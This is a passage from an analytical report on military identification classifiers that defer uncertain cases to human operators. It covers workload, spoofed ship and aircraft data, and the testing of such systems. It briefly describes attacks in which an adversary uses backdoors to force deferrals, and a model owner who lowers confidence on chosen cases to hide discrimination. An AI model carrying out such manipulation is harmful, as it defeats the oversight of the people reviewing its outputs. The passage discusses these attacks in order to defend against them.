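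In both studies the adviser always gave an identity, never "unknown". A classifier that withholds its least reliable labels gives people fewer wrong answers to copy. But the labels it gives will be more accurate, which may make people check them less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Their own experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no alert appeared.

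### How people interpret "unknown"

Suppose a device on a soldier's rifle queries whoever is in the sights, and shows "friend" for a valid reply and "unknown" otherwise. As with an unanswered IFF challenge, how strongly "unknown" suggests an enemy depends on how often friends fail to reply. If half the people in the area are friends and half are enemies, 80 per cent of those shown as "unknown" are enemies when a quarter of the friends' transponders fail, and 67 per cent when half of them do.

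In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published an experiment with a simulated aid of this kind. Some participants knew how reliable the "unknown" reply was, while others worked it out from experience. Those who knew relied on the reply more appropriately. One measure of this reliance is response bias, a person's general readiness to shoot. It should be higher when 80 per cent of "unknown" targets are enemies than when 67 per cent are. In 2011 Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared displays for an aid whose reliability varied. People used the aid better when the display combined identity and reliability than when it showed them separately.

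But information about reliability doesn't always help. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) reports two simulation experiments for Canada's defence research agency, each with 24 volunteers. The volunteers played an infantry soldier at a checkpoint and tried to shoot only enemies. In the first experiment, they did this without help, with a blue light on the rifle that lit up for friends, or with a handheld device that tracked friends' positions. Both aids significantly reduced how often they shot friends.

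The second experiment added a ten-second delay to the handheld device. Volunteers shot enemies about as often as before but shot more friends, and warning them about the delay made no difference. The warning probably failed because it didn't show where a friend had gone in those ten seconds. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time, so a circle of that radius around each reported position might have been more useful.

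The instructions may have made volunteers more willing to shoot. People in pilot studies had worried so much about hitting friendly forces that they held back, so Bryant and Smith told the volunteers in the experiment that the enemy was planning to attack an orphanage. The exact error rates are therefore a weak guide to how a crew with a different briefing would perform. The experiment also included no civilians.

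*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) uses virtual reality to study how a soldier's headset might present uncertain threat assessments.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold considers only how unsure the classifier is. As *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) explains, engineers can instead train the rule for handing over cases so that the person and the program perform best together. This approach is called learning to defer, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives its basic form. A case costs 1 if whoever decides it is wrong and 0 otherwise, and training minimises the average cost:

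*L* = E[(1 − *r*) × 1(*h* ≠ *y*) + *r* × 1(*m* ≠ *y*)]

Here *y* is the true label, *h* the classifier's label and *m* the person's. The variable *r* is 1 if the system hands the case to the person and 0 if it doesn't, and 1(…) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The average loss is lowest if the system hands over the case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best label.

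With invented figures, this rule can give quite different results from a threshold:

| Case | Classifier's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image and no radio contact | 60% | 55% | Classifier |
| Aircraft within radio range | 70% | 95% | Person |
| Local type of fishing boat | 90% | 97% | Person |

With a threshold of 80 per cent, the classifier would pass the blurred image to the person, who judges it worse than the classifier does, and would decide on the fishing boat itself, even though the person is better at judging it. People can do better than even the best possible classifier because they may know things that aren't in its data.

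The blurred image also shows a weakness of the basic rule, which must assign the decision to either the classifier or the person even when neither can identify the object reliably. A military system would need a third option, to hold fire and keep looking. It would also need to weight an attack on an airliner more heavily than a missed threat, whereas the formula weights all errors equally.

To estimate the person's chance of being right, engineers need cases where they know both the person's answer and the object's true identity. Measuring an accuracy of 90 per cent to within 5 points takes about 140 such cases for each kind of object and each set of conditions, and few navies have 140 confirmed encounters with any hostile aircraft. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists missing expert answers and workload allocation as two of the problems that researchers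 worked on in 2025.

Exercises can supply some of the data, but people may perform differently under fire, and the operator on duty may be less experienced than the one whose performance was recorded. If a system's estimates of its operators' ability are too high, it will send them cases they can't judge. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) warns of over-reliance on imperfect experts in such systems, and of unclear accountability when a model and a person share a decision. Military funders are nonetheless interested, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026).

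### Twelve seconds a case

The main practical objection to deferring is that it can overwhelm the people who receive the cases. If a system handles 1,000 tracks an hour and defers on 30 per cent, a single operator gets 300 cases an hour, or one every 12 seconds, which is enough time to read the screen but not to make a radio call.

The cases won't arrive evenly either. Suppose they arrive at random and the operator needs only 10 seconds for an average case, though some take longer than others. A standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of 50 seconds before the operator opens a case, or a minute by the time the review is finished.

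Under this pressure, review can turn into routine approval. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory found that aviators complied with automation more when their mental workload was higher. How much they said they trusted automation didn't predict how they used it, so a navy can't use a questionnaire to identify operators who will approve everything. Routine approval is harder to notice when threats are rare. If 3 of the 300 deferred tracks are hostile, an operator who marks every one "not hostile" is right 99 per cent of the time.

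More staff would help. At a minute a case, 300 cases an hour would keep five people working without breaks. But armed forces often adopt these systems to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that used more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

When the number of operators is fixed, the system can put the most important cases first. Suppose 60 of the 300 deferred tracks each have a 30 per cent probability of being hostile, and the other 240 each have a 2 per cent probability. The expected loss from leaving a track alone is 30 in the first group and 2 in the second, or 2,280 across all 300 tracks. An operator who spends a minute on each of the 60 and makes no mistakes removes 1,800 of this, or 79 per cent. Taking 60 cases in order of arrival would remove about 20 per cent. The ranking also has to allow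 for how soon each object will arrive. Because the ranking depends on accurate probabilities, objects unlike anything in the training data should go near the top whatever their score.

The system can also shorten each review by listing the missing data. Farrell argues that an identification system must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the people who use it, and a bare "unknown" doesn't distinguish them. An operator who reads "no IFF reply, two known friends also silent, radio not tried" knows what to do next. If such messages cut the average review from 60 seconds to 20, one person could handle 180 cases an hour instead of 60. The failed warning in Bryant and Smith's second experiment suggests they need testing, because people can't always act on accurate information.

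If that still isn't enough, commanders can limit attacks to the number that reviewers can check. This is most practical for fixed sites. The first day of the war with Iran had 1,000 targets. If the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team had tried to check them all in a 12-hour shift, each target would have got 43 seconds. With a limit of 100 targets a day, each would have got about seven minutes. But a slower campaign gives the enemy more time to move or fire weapons that an earlier strike would have destroyed.

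The commander of a ship under missile attack can't set such a limit, because the enemy controls the pace. The commander has to decide beforehand what the system does with tracks that nobody has time to review.

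## Interference by an adversary, and how to test that a system defers

An enemy who controls the pace of an attack can often control some of the data. Broken transponders and old files mislead crews by accident, at rates a navy can measure in advance. Those rates can change once fighting starts, because an enemy tries to cause the most useful mistakes. The enemy may suppress data, plant false data, or arrange the data so that the system defers.

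### Suppressed and planted data

Ships get the positions in their AIS broadcasts from satellite navigation (*SeaSpoofFinder*, 2026), which an opponent can jam. An expert told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming hit 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). In such waters, a hostile vessel that stops broadcasting looks the same as hundreds of tankers.

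Planted data can look more convincing than real data. On 22 November 2026, some ship-tracking sites showed a vessel identified as the Khat Shekan, an Iranian oil tanker. By the next day, its signals placed it past the US blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the position was very likely fake and that the ship may not exist. It had no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps throughout its working life. It also had no earlier voyages, and several other tracking services didn't list it.

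The check worked because faking a broadcast is much easier than faking years of entries in records that other people keep. But tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil have sometimes taken the identities of scrapped ships, which have a history in those records. To catch these tankers, a crew has to find the record of the scrapping or look at the ship itself.

### One actor behind several sources

Cross-checking fails if the same actor can influence all the sources. Take a patrol ship that has three reports describing a vessel as civilian. Each report would occur for 90 per cent of civilian vessels and for 10 per cent of hostile ones, namely those in disguise. One vessel in ten in the area is hostile. The probability that this one is hostile depends on how the disguises work:

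| Assumption | Probability that the vessel is hostile |
|---|---|
| Hostile crews fake each report independently | 0.015% |
| One in ten hostile crews fakes all three reports together | 1.5% |
| Half of hostile crews fake all three together | 7% |

The first figure comes from multiplying the likelihoods as if the reports were independent, and it is about a hundredth of the second. The third differs from the second only because more crews use the disguise. A table of likelihoods is therefore partly a forecast of what the opponent will do, and the opponent can make it wrong by acting differently.

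Sources can share a weakness even if different organisations run them. RNT Foundation's *LA/Long Beach VTIS Records Spoofing Event in January 2026 GPS Test Window* (2026) reports that ships approaching Los Angeles and Long Beach lost satellite navigation on the night of 29 January 2026. Within the same hour, aircraft reported the same problem and ground reference stations recorded anomalies. At least seven ships broadcast AIS positions that jumped. This may not have been an attack, but it shows that a single disturbance can affect many receivers at once. *Observations of Spoofing* (2026) notes that the positions in aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts also come from satellite navigation. A false satellite signal could therefore corrupt both AIS and ADS-B, while a ship's own radar would still measure the true position.

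### Tracking origin

Software can't reliably detect copied evidence from the reports alone. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that identical reports can come from either copying or separate observations, and that the two cases can require different conclusions. Bara had a language model write between one and 32 reports from the same invented evidence, which a program then combined as if they were independent. The program's stated range contained the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32.

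Filtering out similar reports didn't solve the problem. The number of groups that one filter found changed by about 1.4 when the reports presented the evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of real origins changed fourfold, and that smaller change could easily be chance. Both results support tagging each observation with its origin from the start, as suggested earlier for Link 16.

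Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, built a record of each output's origin into software that decides whether a robot may hand an object to a person. The software groups outputs that share an origin. For each possible action, it takes the lowest support from any output in each group, then adds these values across groups. Copying every output up to eight times changed none of the 720 decisions.

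The method has two weaknesses against an opponent. First, sources recorded as having separate origins may share a cause, so three sensors affected by the same jammer would still count as three groups. Second, the main version treats a missing source as zero support, which cancels the support from the rest of its group. That is sensible for a robot that can stop and wait, but an opponent who silenced one of a ship's sensors could remove the evidence from several others.

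When nobody has recorded where the evidence came from, a system can assume that its sources overlap. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) lists methods for this, including a "cautious rule" for belief functions. These methods give independent sources less weight than they should have.

### Limiting the influence of one source

A simple safeguard is to cap how much any source can change the probability. If 5 per cent of aircraft are hostile, a report that is 1,000 times as probable for a hostile aircraft as for any other raises the probability to 98 per cent. If that ratio is capped at 20, the same report raises the probability to 51 per cent, below the 91 per cent at which a crew that couldn't defer would attack in the earlier examples. A second source at the cap would raise it to 95 per cent. But the cap also weakens true reports, such as a correct intercept of a fire-control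 radar.

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, vary the limit according to how far the system trusts each source. Their program estimates what each sensor should be able to see, compares this with what the sensor reports, and gives less weight to sensors whose reports don't match. In a simulated city, this removed 94 per cent of the error that attacks caused. Hallyburton and Pajic assume an attacker who already holds valid cryptographic keys. The same danger exists on Link 16, where encryption doesn't show that a report is true.

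This kind of trust in a source depends on its agreement with other trusted sources and with physical laws. If an opponent influences most of the sources, a source the opponent hasn't influenced may look faulty.

### When the opponent wants a deferral

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that an adversary can deliberately trigger a classifier's fallback and shift most of the work onto it. On a ship, the fallback is usually an operator. An operator who can review 60 tracks an hour can keep up with 60 deferrals an hour, but if an opponent adds 240 ambiguous decoys an hour, only one track in five gets a review. Reviewing the most suspicious tracks first helps less if the decoys are designed to look suspicious.

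Deferring can still protect a system against some opponents. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, model a game in which a classifier's owner announces a rule and people then spend resources to disguise themselves. They prove that the option to defer, used optimally, never leaves the owner worse off. In one of their cases, the classifier defers on a disguise that would otherwise just have passed. If the loss from a deferral is a fifth of the loss from an error, the owner's loss in that case falls by 80 per cent.

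However, in this model people gain only if the classifier accepts them. A hostile pilot who wants the ship to hold fire gains as much from "undecided" as from "friend" if the crew does nothing further. The two-part rule proposed earlier has the same weakness, because an opponent who suppresses enough sources can keep the system from reaching the minimum evidence.

Each deferral should trigger an action that an opponent can't easily prevent, such as a radio call, a closer look by an aircraft or a change of course. This is safer than firing on undecided tracks, which could let the opponent provoke attacks on airliners. The system should also raise an alarm when deferrals suddenly increase, and operators should review some tracks at random so that an opponent can't predict which ones they will skip.

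People with access to the software can also abuse deferral. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows that a model's owner can lower its confidence on chosen cases while leaving its labels correct. Its example is a lender that hides discrimination by sending some applicants to endless review. An accuracy test would miss this, but a calibration test can reveal it, because the model's accuracy on those cases is far higher than its confidence.

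However, the testers need cases of the kind that the tampering affects, because if it lowers confidence by 40 percentage points on 1 per cent of aircraft, the average over all aircraft falls by only 0.4 points.

### Testing against a deceiver

When a system's answers are compared with the truth, the result depends partly on how good the deceiver was. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, therefore compare a system with human experts who get the same information. If a clever deception makes both do worse, the difference between them should stay roughly the same.

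From 2004 to 2006, experimenters tested RAID, a program funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to estimate where hidden enemy fighters were in a city. They ran sets of 20 to 30 simulated battles, in which a commander had four human assistants half the time and RAID the other half. Five or six people, typically retired officers, played the enemy without a script and didn't know whether the commander had RAID or human assistants.

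To score an estimate, the team drew circles around the estimated positions and enlarged them until they contained half of the real positions. A radius of 76 metres or less was enough for 60 per cent of RAID's estimates, while the same share of the human staff's estimates required up to 115 metres. A radius of 50 metres or less was enough for 34 per cent of RAID's estimates and about 10 per cent of the staff's.

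This is good evidence that RAID could compete with people under deception, but adding wrong positions to an estimate can only improve its score, because each one adds another circle. Comparing a system with experts also can't show that it is safe, since the same trick might fool both. A navy needs to compare the system's answers with the truth to find out how many airliners it would call hostile, and with the experts' answers to find out whether better fusion could have avoided those mistakes.

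### Coverage and error

RAID's scoring did not allow for the answer "not enough data". A system that can defer needs at least two figures to measure its performance. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system receives 1,000 tracks, labels 700 and gets 7 of those wrong, its coverage is 70 per cent and its selective error is 1 per cent.

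A system's error rate and coverage are each easy to improve alone. A system that answers only the ten clearest cases may make no errors, and one that answers every case has full coverage.

Testers also need to know which cases the system defers. Imagine a classifier that would get 50 of the 1,000 tracks wrong if it had to label them all. Three ways of deferring on 300 tracks give very different results:

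| Tracks it defers on | Errors among 700 answered | Errors it would have made on the 300 deferred | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard ones | 7 | 43 | 1% |
| Random ones | 35 | 15 | 5% |
| Mostly easy ones | 48 | 2 | 6.9% |

Deferring on easy tracks wastes operators' time and leaves the errors in place. Testers can detect this by turning off the option to defer and rerunning the deferred cases.

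*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) removed the option "Unknown" from two-answer questions on which language models had deferred. The models then got about 66 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper takes this as a sign of bias, since the models could often answer. But a system that is right 66 per cent of the time should still defer if errors are harmful enough, so testers should compare its accuracy with the threshold for acting, not with chance.

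An overall figure can also hide the conditions in which a system fails. The 700 answers and seven errors might break down like this:

| Condition | Tracks | Answered | Wrong | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources working, recent data | 800 | 650 | 2 | 0.3% |
| No IFF data | 150 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Newest data over an hour old | 50 | 10 | 3 | 30% |

An opponent who can block IFF can move most tracks from the first row to the second. The overall 1 per cent is then of little use to a crew, because it depends on how often each condition occurred in the test.

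Rare classes need their own figures for a similar reason. If only 30 of the 1,000 tracks were airliners, and the system labelled 15 of them, three as hostile, it would be wrong about one in five of the airliners it labelled. Its overall selective error could still be 1 per cent.

### How many trials are enough

A system that makes no errors in *n* independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent.

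Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. If they plan to allow one error, they need about 4,750. Only answered cases count towards selective error, so a system with 70 per cent coverage needs about 4,300 tracks to produce 3,000 answers. The seven errors in 700 answers in the example are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9 per cent.

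The formula applies only if future cases resemble the trials, and an opponent will try to make them different. Testers may learn little more from 3,000 simulated attacks written from one plan than from a handful. Part of the test should therefore use opponents who can improvise, as the RAID battles did, although such trials take too long to run 3,000 of them.

### A requirement that testers could check

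The sample below is for a ship's decision aid that labels aircraft. Its figures are illustrative, and a navy would have to choose its own.

| Clause | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Within 10 seconds, the system labels each track hostile, friendly or civilian, or reports "undecided". | Time every response. |
| 2. It calls fewer than 0.1 per cent of the civilian aircraft it labels hostile, at 95 per cent confidence. | Collect 3,000 labelled civilian aircraft with no such error. |
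| 3. With all sources working, it labels at least 70 per cent of all tracks and 60 per cent of hostile ones. | Count labels on a mix of tracks fixed in advance. |
| 4. With any one source missing, clause 2 still holds and coverage is at least 40 per cent. | Repeat the tests with each source switched off. |
| 5. It never calls a track hostile on data that is all more than five minutes old. | Delay the data, and save old records again under new dates. |
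| 6. Copies of a report change neither the label nor the probability. | Send each report eight times by different routes. |
| 7. No single false source can produce the label "hostile". | Falsify each source in turn. |
| 8. It would have been wrong at least five times as often on deferred tracks as on labelled ones. | Turn deferral off and rerun the deferred tracks. |
| 9. When an opponent tries to cause deferrals, operators still open 95 per cent of hostile undecided tracks within a minute. | Run exercises with an unscripted opponent and a normal crew. |
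| 10. The display shows whether data is missing, old, conflicting or unfamiliar. | Cause each problem and check the reason shown. |

Clauses 2 and 3 belong together, because a supplier could meet clause 2 alone by deferring on everything and clause 3 alone by guessing. With five sources, clause 4 requires testing six conditions, which takes at least 18,000 labelled civilian aircraft. Recorded airline traffic could supply many of them if testers remove one source at a time, but most hostile tracks would have to come from exercises and simulations.

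Under clause 7, even a genuine intercept of a fire-control radar needs support from another source, though a navy might accept an exception for an attack already under way. The test in clause 9 covers the crew as well as the software, so a navy would have to repeat it after cutting staff. The supplier shouldn't see the test cases beforehand, or it could tune the system to pass them.

### Who does the testing

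The US directive on autonomous weapons requires testing but sets no figure for coverage or selective error. The main independent check is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). By law, it must oversee operational testing of all major weapon programmes, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. Operational testing checks whether a weapon would be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specifications. Operational tests of a classifier should include missing data and interference by an adversary.

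In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his argument that redundant functions were slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO says several factors contributed.

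GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. Their concern is plausible, because checking clauses like the ones above takes specialists and time. But the staff have an interest in the size of their office, and a higher risk doesn't prove that a faulty weapon got through.

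New software may also avoid this office. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's faster routes for developing and buying weapons. Staff feared that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational tests.
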